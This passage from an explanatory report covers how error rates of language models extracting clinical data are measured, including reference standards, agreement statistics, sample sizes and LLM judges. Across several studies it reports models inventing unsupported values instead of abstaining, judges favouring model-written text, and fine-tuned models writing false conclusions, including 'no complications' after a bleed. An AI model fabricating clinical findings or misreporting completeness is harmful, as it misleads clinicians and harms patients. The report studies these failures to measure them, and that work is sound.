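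Their article is a perspective with no new data, and they say they know of no large study of recall errors in clinical AI tools. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) provides some independent support for the point about detection. It tested models as checkers of AI-written notes and found that they tended to overlook omissions. Listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note helped only partly. This method also requires the full source text, so it would not reveal a passage that the retrieval step had missed.

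It is less clear that retrieval is the main source of errors. In support, Sivaraman and colleagues generally found that models interpreted notes well, but that it remained unresolved which notes to include and which to believe. The clinical researchers didn't know how the database categorised notes, so choosing the right ones took hours of discussion with the technical team. Better retrieval wouldn't have solved every problem, because one team wanted information that the notes often didn't mention and that only the images could supply.

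The cardiac registry study is evidence to the contrary. Matheson and colleagues gave the models only the documents assigned to each question, so the models didn't have to search the whole record. The models still made many errors and rarely used the option to abstain. Some of the assigned documents may have lacked the answer, because the researchers relied partly on a model's output to decide which documents to assign. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the errors.

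Retrieval also can't explain errors on a single CT report, which fits easily into one prompt. As models can read more text at once, clinics will need to leave out less of each record. Roberts and colleagues accept this but expect records to keep growing too. They are probably right that missed findings are harder to notice than invented ones, but it is still unknown whether missed findings are also more common.

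Even when a model has every relevant note, the notes may conflict. An earlier note may list the patient as a current smoker and a later one as a former smoker. The later note is usually the better source, but clinicians sometimes copy old entries into new notes, so a recent note may contain outdated information. If the schema doesn't specify which note takes precedence, the model has to choose, and it may not choose consistently across patients.

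### Reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often helps with problems that take several steps. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

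*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking models to reason step by step usually made their results on clinical text worse. The study tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, including extraction, classification, question answering and summarisation. Each model did the tasks once with a prompt for the answer alone and once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning prompt lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). Some of the best models lost little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. Weaker models generally lost more. Losses also tended to be larger when the reasoning was longer, and numbers, units and abbreviations were especially common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

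To find out what went wrong, Wu and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for errors in the reasoning of four models:

| Model | Reasoning with a hallucination | Reasoning with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B (medical) | 27.5% | 87.8% |

These rates come from three tasks in which the models had to diagnose patients' disease or predict whether they would die, so they aren't extraction error rates. An "omission" is a relevant fact left out of the reasoning, not an empty field. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with about 97% of the hallucinations that o3 had flagged, but this doesn't show how many o3 missed. The rates also can't show that reasoning caused the errors, because the answer-only prompt produced no reasoning to compare.

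Kim and colleagues found the opposite on other medical tasks. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

Both findings can hold because the tasks were different. Kim and colleagues used questions that tested medical knowledge and judgement, such as spotting that a question is nonsense or that none of the listed answers is correct. Reasoning through such a question can expose a mistake. Extracting "14 mm" from the CT report is mostly copying, and long reasoning gives the model more chances to bring in the old measurement or an assumption about the patient. Wu and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation, since the losses were smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the input. Reasoning may still be useful for fields that require arithmetic or putting events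 in order.

Asking for steps in the prompt also differs from using a model trained to reason. In Wu and colleagues' results, when the prompt asked only for the answer, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with its built-in reasoning on and 33.9 with it off. Keeping the built-in reasoning on and asking for steps as well lowered the score to 37.1. A clinic should therefore be wary of adding "think step by step" to an extraction prompt, but these results are no reason to avoid reasoning models.

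Reasoning models may call for caution for a different reason. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining from answering. A reasoning model could therefore read a note better and still be more likely to fill in what the note leaves out.

### Whether current models still guess

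Recent models still guess, some far more than others. Kalai and colleagues (2026) also compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on the same set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained, yet its accuracy was only slightly lower.

However, these questions tested recall of facts. A model that invents an answer to a history question might still correctly report that a CT report doesn't mention smoking, so the difference may not apply to extraction. The timeline experiment, published in October 2026, is closer to the clinic's task, and its model abstained reliably only when the evidence was entirely missing.

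A clinic can run a similar test on its own model by taking reports that contain a finding, deleting the words that support it, and counting how often the model still enters a value. It should also try deleting only part of the evidence, such as the date of a previous scan, because a model that correctly enters nothing when all the evidence is gone may still enter an unsupported value when some of it remains.

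## How error rates are measured

To measure how often its model is wrong, a clinic needs a reference standard, which is a set of correct answers for a sample of its reports. Two teams testing the same model can publish very different error rates if only one accepts nearly correct dates, or if one counts errors per sentence and the other per patient.

### Making a reference standard

Usually, two abstractors extract the same fields independently, as in the cardiac registries, and neither sees the model's answers. They follow a written guide with rules for doubtful cases, such as which measurement to record when a nodule has three. A third person, usually a senior clinician, then resolves their disagreements, a step called adjudication. People who instead start from the model's answers and correct them, as the experts in the dementia score study did, tend to leave plausible mistakes in place,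 and these are then counted as correct.

Experts often disagree when they read the same report. In *SIFTING*, Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues (2026) asked three lung physicians and a radiologist to read 130 radiology reports and work out the T-stage of each lung cancer, which describes the size and local spread of the tumour. Their instructions were to count only confirmed findings, so "possible invasion" did not raise the stage. Working alone, all four gave the same answer for 77 reports. After discussion, they agreed on 118.

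The system's score for the same output depended on which answers it was compared with. On the 76 reports where the experts had agreed from the start, it made 4 errors, so it was 95% correct. On the larger set of 115, which included reports the experts had needed to discuss, it made 12 errors and was 90% correct. This implies an error rate of about 20% on the discussed reports. The system matched individual experts 82% of the time on average, about as often as they matched each other. A team that drops the reports its experts disagree about will get the highest of these scores, since reports that are hard for people seem to be hard for models too.

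### When an answer counts as correct

Under exact matching, an extracted value is correct only if it is identical to the reference value after clean-up. This suits fields with a short list of allowed values, such as the side of the body. For dates, measurements and names, many teams also give credit for near misses. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, counted exact matches first and then checked how many of the remaining dates were within 14 days of the reference. A 14-day error hardly matters in a ten-year survival study, but it would invalidate a measure of how quickly a hospital treats sepsis.

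When the extracted finding is a name, such as a diagnosis, the measured error rate can depend more on the matching rule than on the model. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) extracted data from 300,720 discharge summaries in a public hospital dataset and compared the diagnoses with the billing codes for the same admissions. They found that 4.3% of the extracted diagnoses matched a code's title exactly. For the same diagnoses, the share rose to 15.8% when the software expanded abbreviations and ignored stock phrases such as "unspecified", and to 44.9% when it accepted similar wording. These figures don't measure accuracy, because billing codes and doctors' diagnoses serve different purposes.

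A scoring rule must also cover fields whose values can't be determined from the text. Nachbar and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to fill in research forms from German notes on prostate cancer patients, with "unknown" as the default. They assigned each field one of six outcomes. The shares below come from their ten test patients.

| Reference standard | Model's answer | Share of fields |
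|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% |
| Blank | A value | 2.5% |

The 83.8% accuracy published by Nachbar and colleagues counts a correct "unknown" as a success. Accuracy was 88% on fields for which the reference had a value, but the model correctly answered "unknown" on only 47% of the fields for which it had none. A clinic worried about fabrication needs this last figure, because the other two don't measure how often the model adds a value where the reference has none. The researchers traced most of the added values to confusion between two kinds of cancer stage, so those were mis-recordings rather than fabrications.

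### From counts to scores

Suppose the lung clinic tests its model on 100 CT reports, all of which state whether the patient has a pleural effusion. According to the reference standard, 20 patients have one.

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Model: absent | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the common scores come from these four counts.

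| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all answers | 92 ÷ 100 = 92% |
| Precision | Correct "present" answers ÷ all "present" answers | 18 ÷ 24 = 75% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Correct "present" answers ÷ all effusions in the reports | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Specificity | Correct "absent" answers ÷ all reports without an effusion | 74 ÷ 80 = 92.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.82 |
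| Cohen's kappa | (Agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.77 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is closer to the lower of the two. It is convenient for ranking models, but a clinic that is more concerned about missed findings than false ones should look at recall separately.

Chance agreement in the kappa formula depends on how often each answer occurs. The model's answer is "present" in 24% of reports and the reference answer is "present" in 20%. If the answers were unrelated, both would be "present" in 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of reports and both "absent" in 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.77. A program that answered "absent" for every report would have 80% accuracy on these reports but zero recall and zero kappa.

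Researchers also use kappa to measure inter-rater agreement, but it can be low even when raters mostly agree if one answer is very common. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 extracted values as wrong, but only one value is flagged by both. They agree on 92 values, 91 that neither flagged and one that both did. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Gwet's AC1, an alternative for such lopsided data, is 0.91 because it uses a lower estimate of chance agreement, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

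Schwethelm and colleagues used AC1 to measure agreement among the three doctors who checked their dataset, reasoning that raw agreement looks too good when nearly every extraction is correct. For past medical history, however, raw agreement was 90.4% and AC1 was 90.1%, so the correction made almost no difference. A high AC1 means that the doctors mostly agreed about which values were right, but it is little evidence of whether they noticed the same errors. Kappa is a better measure of that, even if it is low.

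### Rare findings

Precision depends on how common a finding is, even if the model reads every report equally well. Take a finding that is present in 1% of reports and a model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among 10,000 reports, 100 contain the finding and the model records 95 of them. It also records the finding in 2% of the other 9,900 reports, which is 198 false positives. Of the 293 recorded findings, 95 are real, a precision of 32%. In general:

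precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 20% of reports contained the finding, the same model would have a precision of 92%. Developers often raise the prevalence in a test set by adding positive cases so that there are enough to score. Recall measured on such a set should still hold in ordinary use, but precision will not, so the clinic has to recalculate precision using its own prevalence. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 1%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

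Accuracy does not reflect any of this. The model in the example is correct on 98% of the reports, while a program that never recorded the finding would be correct on 99%.

### Errors per sentence, per field and per record

Some studies report no error rate. In the dementia review by Adiniaev and colleagues, only 2 of 11 studies measured hallucinations or errors. Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. Much of that range may come from differences in what researchers count and what they divide by.

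The 1.47% hallucination rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 mock consultations, using 18 experimental set-ups. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%). All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the product they tested.

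There were nine omissions for every hallucination, although the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. Small talk that no note needs also lowers the omission rate, because it adds sentences to the transcripts.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted the documents that contained errors. They gave GPT-4 the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Reviewers found a hallucination in 42% of its summaries and an omission in 47%, and only 33% had no errors of any kind. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the first study's 1.47% is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the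 42%. The 191 hallucinated sentences in the first study average 0.42 per note, so at most 42% of its notes could have contained one. That maximum falls to 36% because a single set-up produced 54 of the hallucinations in its 25 notes.

The San Francisco figure also includes errors caused partly by how the notes were prepared for the test. Software that removed names and other details to protect privacy sometimes removed medical content too, and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. Williams and colleagues classified 48 hallucinations and attributed 15 to these gaps. Without those 15, the share of summaries with a hallucination would be between 27% and 42%. Both studies tested models that are long out of date, so neither is a guide to current error rates.

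An error rate can also depend on which pieces of text are counted. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, reviewers excluded 269 titles from AI-written rehabilitation reports and found hallucinations in 107 of the remaining 1,190 phrases, or 9.0%. If they had included the titles and found no hallucinations in them, the rate would have been 7.3%.

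Extraction errors are usually counted per field or per record. Suppose a record has 50 fields, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole record is correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The next table gives the share of error-free records for other combinations of field count and per-field accuracy.

| Accuracy per field | 10 fields | 50 fields | 200 fields |
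|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Errors may cluster in difficult records, leaving more of the others free of errors, but the evidence is mixed. Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, found that errors were spread across reports roughly as independence would predict. In the discharge summaries, Schwethelm and colleagues found an accuracy of 95.2% for single items of past medical history and 72.8% for whole cases. With about 12 items per case, only about 54% of cases would have been entirely correct if errors were independent. Some of the difference arises because cases vary in length, but the errors probably clustered too.

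Clustering of errors in some records doesn't change the total number of errors. At 98% accuracy per field, a record with 50 fields still contains one error on average. The relevant measure for a study that uses only the smoking field is that field's error rate. The share of records with an error is more useful to a clinician who relies on the whole record or a manager who has to budget for corrections.

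### How serious the errors are

A misspelt street name and a missed cancer count equally in an error rate, so some researchers also grade severity. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They rated 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions (286) outnumbered major hallucinations (84).

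They then placed the major errors on a grid adapted from medical device safety. The grid rates each error by its likelihood, from under 1% to over 90%, and by its worst plausible consequence, up to the death of several patients. A rare error with a grave consequence can therefore rank above a common, minor one.

In the San Francisco study, one emergency physician graded each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67 and inaccuracies 0.70, so the two studies rank the error types in opposite orders. This may be because many of the San Francisco hallucinations were routine advice, such as when to come back to hospital. *Implementation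 of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the simpler major/minor test in a Japanese hospital and rated 5 of 6 fabrications as major, but six cases are too few to resolve the disagreement.

All these grades concern the care of the patient in the note, so they may not fit when the extracted data are used for something else, as they often are. A wrong smoking status might do no harm on a list of patients who need a follow-up scan, but it affects the main result in a study of smoking and lung cancer. It makes sense to grade each field by what the data are for, before anyone sees the model's errors.

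### How many records to check

The number of checks determines how precisely a clinic can know its error rate. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected accuracy, E is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Schwethelm and colleagues assumed an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gave 171 cases for each section of the discharge summary.

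This formula fails when the sample contains no errors. If a clinic checks 300 values and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 300 values would be correct (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

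*VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system that prepares patient summaries for meetings of cancer specialists. The system extracted date of birth and sex correctly for all 1,180 patients, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still runs from 99.7% to 100%. These were the easiest fields, so the result doesn't show how accurately the system extracts tumour stage.

Measuring recall for rare findings requires much larger samples. A random sample of 300 reports contains about three with a finding that occurs in 1% of reports. If the model finds all three, its recall could still be as low as 37%. The clinic would have to search for more positive cases, and a search based on the model's own output would find only cases the model had already detected.

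Fields from the same patient carry less information than the same number of fields from different patients, because one confusing note can affect several answers. Nachbar and colleagues tested 395 fields from only ten patients, all from one German department, and they name this as a limitation.

### Errors in the reference standard

A model's correct answer can be counted as an error if the reference standard is wrong. Nachbar and colleagues took their reference answers from a research database that nurses and physicians had filled in during routine work. A medical physicist checked the entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction. A perfect model would therefore have scored about 92.5% against the original data. The researchers used the corrected entries for the test, but they only spot-checked the entries for the 90 patients used to develop the prompts.

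Gaps in the database can make a model's error rate look higher than it is. For 24 patients in the larger group, the database had no date for the ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, but the model supplied one. All 24 were counted as mismatches. On review, 23 of the notes contained an ECOG score, and the model had the right date in 14 cases. The other ten answers were wrong, so it would also be misleading to assume that the model was right whenever the database was blank.

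Adjudication can introduce errors of its own if it covers only part of the data. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a trained human annotator on 4,232 values from breast cancer pathology reports. The two gave the same answer for 3,884 values, and the researchers accepted all of these as correct without checking. A physician who didn't know which answer came from which source reviewed the 348 disagreements:

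| Physician's decision | Values | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 184 | 52.9% |
| The annotator was right | 154 | 44.3% |
| Neither was right | 10 | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's published accuracy is (3,884 + 184) ÷ 4,232 = 96.1%, and the annotator's is (3,884 + 154) ÷ 4,232 = 95.4%. The difference was not statistically significant.

These figures are probably too high for both GPT-4o and the annotator, because any mistake they shared counts as correct. If both were wrong about 2% of the values on which they agreed, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to 94.3% and the annotator's to 93.6%. The comparison between them would not change, but GPT-4o's error rate would be almost 50% higher than the published one. Other models in the study would be at a disadvantage, because they would be marked wrong each time they avoided a shared mistake. Shared mistakes are plausible because the reports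 sometimes gave conflicting tumour sizes in different sections, and the study's instructions didn't specify which to use.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long called this discrepancy analysis. According to the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, it is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new test in 55 of the 86 disagreements, but the researchers didn't change any result because they hadn't run the third test on samples where the first two agreed. An extraction study could avoid the bias by having the adjudicator also check a random sample of the agreements.

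Other details of the pathology study could have favoured either side. The physician could consult a second copy of GPT-4o, which might have favoured GPT-4o's answers. The annotator had worked from the original paper reports, while the physician saw scanned text with personal details removed, so some of the annotator's correct answers may have looked unsupported. But the researchers sided with the annotator in all 23 disagreements where the scan seemed faulty. Because the result depends so much on these rules, 184 to 154 is weak evidence that either the annotator or GPT-4o was better.

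### Models as scorers

Expert checking is slow, so researchers increasingly have a second language model do the scoring, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the output, a set of criteria, and either the source text or a reference answer, then returns a verdict. *Artificial Authority* describes one evaluation in which a judge took 22 seconds per clinical summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

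LLM judges can do well on narrow questions with clear criteria, such as whether "RUL" matches "right upper lobe". *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge sorting answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a model's answer. A clinician checked its work and found a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96 on each task.

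Finding errors without a reference answer is harder. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with clinical experts on German hospital texts. Recall for errors in letters to cancer patients ranged from 0.13 to 0.90, depending on the model and prompt. The judge with the highest recall also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, which suggests that it flagged a lot of correct text. The audit didn't include leading commercial models, which may do better.

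Omissions are also measured less reliably. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge's agreement with a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.79 for the accuracy of answers but 0.44 for their completeness. Some scoring methods don't measure omissions at all. The one in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* splits a note into single claims and has GPT-4o check each against the transcript. This measures precision, so a note that left out half the findings could still get full marks.

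Judges may also favour text written by models. Pakull and colleagues showed six judges pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a human and one by a model, and then swapped the order. The judges reversed 17% to 34% of their choices, and all six switched towards the model's summary more often than towards the human's. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* found that GPT-4, Gemini and Llama all preferred GPT-4's draft replies to clinicians' replies. In extraction, a judge may similarly misread a note in the same way as the model it is scoring. *VISTA Architect* used GPT-5 both to write the final patient information and to score all 17,700 extracted values. Clinicians checked the judge's work for 30 of the 1,180 patients.

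Even a good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose 2% of extracted values are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 values, it flags 180 real errors and 196 correct values. The measured error rate is 3.8%, nearly double the true one. If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the estimate:

true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (judge's recall − false alarm rate)

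With the numbers above, this is (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 2%. The correction works only if experts have checked the judge on similar data, including a sample of the values it didn't flag. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate their judge, and another 21 used four or fewer.

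## Error rates on single reports

A model extracting data from a single report does not have to find the right notes first, but published accuracies still range from about 60% to 100%. The differences come from the choice of model, the type of field, the layout of the report and the strictness of the scoring.

### One ultrasound report, 185 fields

Specialists use ultrasound to look for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) extracted 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. To keep patient data private, they used only models that could run on a personal computer: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, and two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These have about 20, 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively, the values a model learns in training. A research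 assistant extracted the same fields by hand.

The reference standard was an expert sonographer's double-checked answers. An extracted value, including "not mentioned", was correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation.

| Extracted by | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between reports | Wrong fields per report (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
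| gpt-oss-20b | 86.0% | 6.9 points | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 4.7 points | 39 |
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 2.1 points | 3 |

The best model, gpt-oss-20b, did well on dates and numbers but much worse on text and on categorical fields, which require a choice from a list.

| Type of field | Number of fields | Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
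| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Categorical | 157 | 77.3% |

To fill in a categorical field, a model often has to recognise a negation or match the sonographer's wording to a term on the list. When it fails, it usually enters a plausible value that the field allows. In date and number fields, the model mostly omitted values or didn't split measurements into their parts, and a format rule can detect many of these errors. The research assistant rarely misread a report. A typical error was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not enter them in separate fields.

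The two tables aren't quite consistent. Weighted by the number of fields, the accuracies in the second table average about 78%, not 86%, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The second table may leave out some fields that the reports didn't mention, which are often easy to get right. The ranking of the field types is therefore more reliable than the exact figures, especially as only two fields were dates.

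On a few reports, gpt-oss-20b scored far below its average, at under 65%, which means at least 65 wrong fields in each. Some of these reports had an unusual format, and one misreading led to others, while some contained many negated or conditional findings. The smaller models' scores varied less from report to report but were generally lower.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that named the seven most important fields. Accuracy was 88.8% with this prompt and 87.0% with the ordinary one, a small difference compared with the variation between reports. They conclude that the errors come from the model's limitations rather than gaps in the instructions. But as they describe it, the new prompt told the model which fields mattered, not how to fill them in, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether better definitions or worked examples would help.

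### Copying and interpreting

A much larger study shows the same contrast between types of field. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 open models, none newer than mid-2025, with six kinds of prompt on about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports. The reports were in English, Dutch and Czech and covered six groups of diseases. The table gives scores for the best combination of model and prompt, next to the agreement between human annotators on the same measure.

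| Field | Best model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: thickness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Melanoma: count of dividing cells | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sarcoma: tumour size | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Soft-tissue tumour: reason for the pathology request (Dutch) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sarcoma: necrosis (dead tissue) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma: report revision | 0.30 | 0.59 |

For categorical fields, the researchers averaged the recall for each possible answer, so mistakes on a rare answer lower the score a lot. A score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were wrong. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best of 90 combinations on the same reports they used for scoring.

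Spaanderman and colleagues argue that ambiguity in the task often limits performance more than the models' shortcomings do. The results for extracting the reason for the pathology request support this claim, since people agreed with each other no better than the model agreed with them. The results for necrosis don't support it, because the best model did much worse than the annotators, who agreed well enough to suggest that the text was clear to people.

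Extracting a count from a report can require interpretation. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, on 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic that also supplied one of Spaanderman and colleagues' six tasks. The model scored 87% to 96% on copying standard ratings of brain shrinkage and small-vessel damage, but it gave the right number of infarcts (areas of tissue killed by a blocked vessel) in only 66% of reports. Most of the errors were about whether the report gave a number at all, and the model rarely miscounted.

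Better prompts improved accuracy. When Mouheb and colleagues added three worked examples from similar reports, accuracy rose from 66% to 81% on the number of infarcts and from 80% to 92% on the number of microbleeds. Spaanderman and colleagues had the most success with breaking the task into a chain of smaller questions. Where this worked best, it improved on plain instructions by 12.7% on average.

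The number of questions in a request can also affect accuracy. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (Mallick and Roy, 2026), a small model, Nimble 9B, was 86.2% accurate when answering 25 questions at once and more accurate when answering two at a time. Li and colleagues gave their models all 185 fields in one prompt, so the length of the schema may have caused some of the errors they attribute to the model.

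### Prescribed drugs and injected drugs

Doctors' indirect wording causes similar problems in discharge summaries. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) screened 859 summaries from the infectious diseases service of a Sydney hospital. One researcher, working alone, labelled every summary and found that 149 patients had injected drugs. Llama 3.3, from December 2024, performed best overall of eight models. It answered true or false for each label.

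| Label | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine use | 98.4% | 100% |
| Heroin use | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Any injecting drug use | 81.9% | 99.2% |
| Injecting in the past 30 days | 93.9% | 56.1% |
| Injecting longer ago | 92.9% | 34.7% |
| Misuse of prescription opioids | 78.6% | 26.8% |

The model did best when the summary was likely to name the drug, and worst when it had to work out when a patient had injected or whether an opioid was a prescribed painkiller. In 27 cases it recorded misuse when the patient was taking opioids for pain. It also wrongly labelled 71 patients as currently injecting, though none of their summaries explicitly mentioned current use. Some of these errors may be mis-recordings, in which old drug use was given the wrong date, and others may be fabrications, but the published figures don't distinguish the two.

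The labels also contradicted one another. The published figures imply that the model labelled about 160 patients as current injectors but only 123 as ever having injected drugs, so it must have given dozens of patients the first label without the second.

The model was still much better than billing codes, the usual method, at finding people who inject drugs. The best combination of codes found only 31.5% of them. But the model found 107 of 121 patients under 52 and only 15 of 28 older ones, so a study based on its output would underestimate drug injection among older patients.

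In the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, Klenske describes a study in which six academic centres each collected 500 radiology reports and used the same prompt to ask models hosted on site whether each report showed a given condition. The five conditions included liver metastases, fractures of the neck and pneumonia. One centre compared eight models, and the best was right about 95% of the time. Pneumonia was harder than other diagnoses because the wording of the reports often left the diagnosis uncertain.

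### How often models invent findings

Two German studies report very different hallucination rates. The first, *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026), used gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025. The model sorted each report in a hospital's archive into one of 150 templates and filled in the template's fields, entering "not mentioned" where the report gave no information. Five trainee radiologists then corrected the output for 920 X-ray and CT reports. They found unsupported content in the output for 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports.

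Other errors were much more common. The trainees changed 11.3% of the 24,638 fields, and only 143 of the 920 reports needed no change. Some of these changes probably affected only the wording, since many fields held free text. A senior radiologist examined the 100 reports in which the output differed most from the corrected version. The main error was missing content in 63 reports, wrong or misplaced content in 29, and a hallucination in 4.

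The true rates are probably higher, because the trainees corrected the model's answers instead of starting from the reports. They also didn't correct reports for which the model had picked an unsuitable template. The pipeline then processed 2.1 million reports with no human check. At a rate of 1%, more than 20,000 of them would contain something unsupported.

An omission can be hard to spot in an empty field, because "not mentioned" is the right answer for many fields. Puttkammer and colleagues are therefore only partly right to consider omissions an easier problem than inventions on the grounds that only omissions leave a field visibly empty.

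The second study found hallucinations in about a quarter of outputs. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) seven small models on 1,900 reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Each model then read the detailed findings of 100 other reports and wrote the short conclusion that a radiologist would normally add. Radiologists checked the conclusions from the four best models, all from 2024 and with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

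Each of these models hallucinated in 23% to 25% of its conclusions. The most common error was naming the wrong side of the body (44.7% of hallucinations), followed by naming the wrong blood vessel (30.7%). Many of these were mis-recordings, in which the findings named a different side or vessel. Others were fabrications, such as an artery that the findings never mentioned. In one case, all four models wrote that there had been no complications, although the patient had bled during the procedure.

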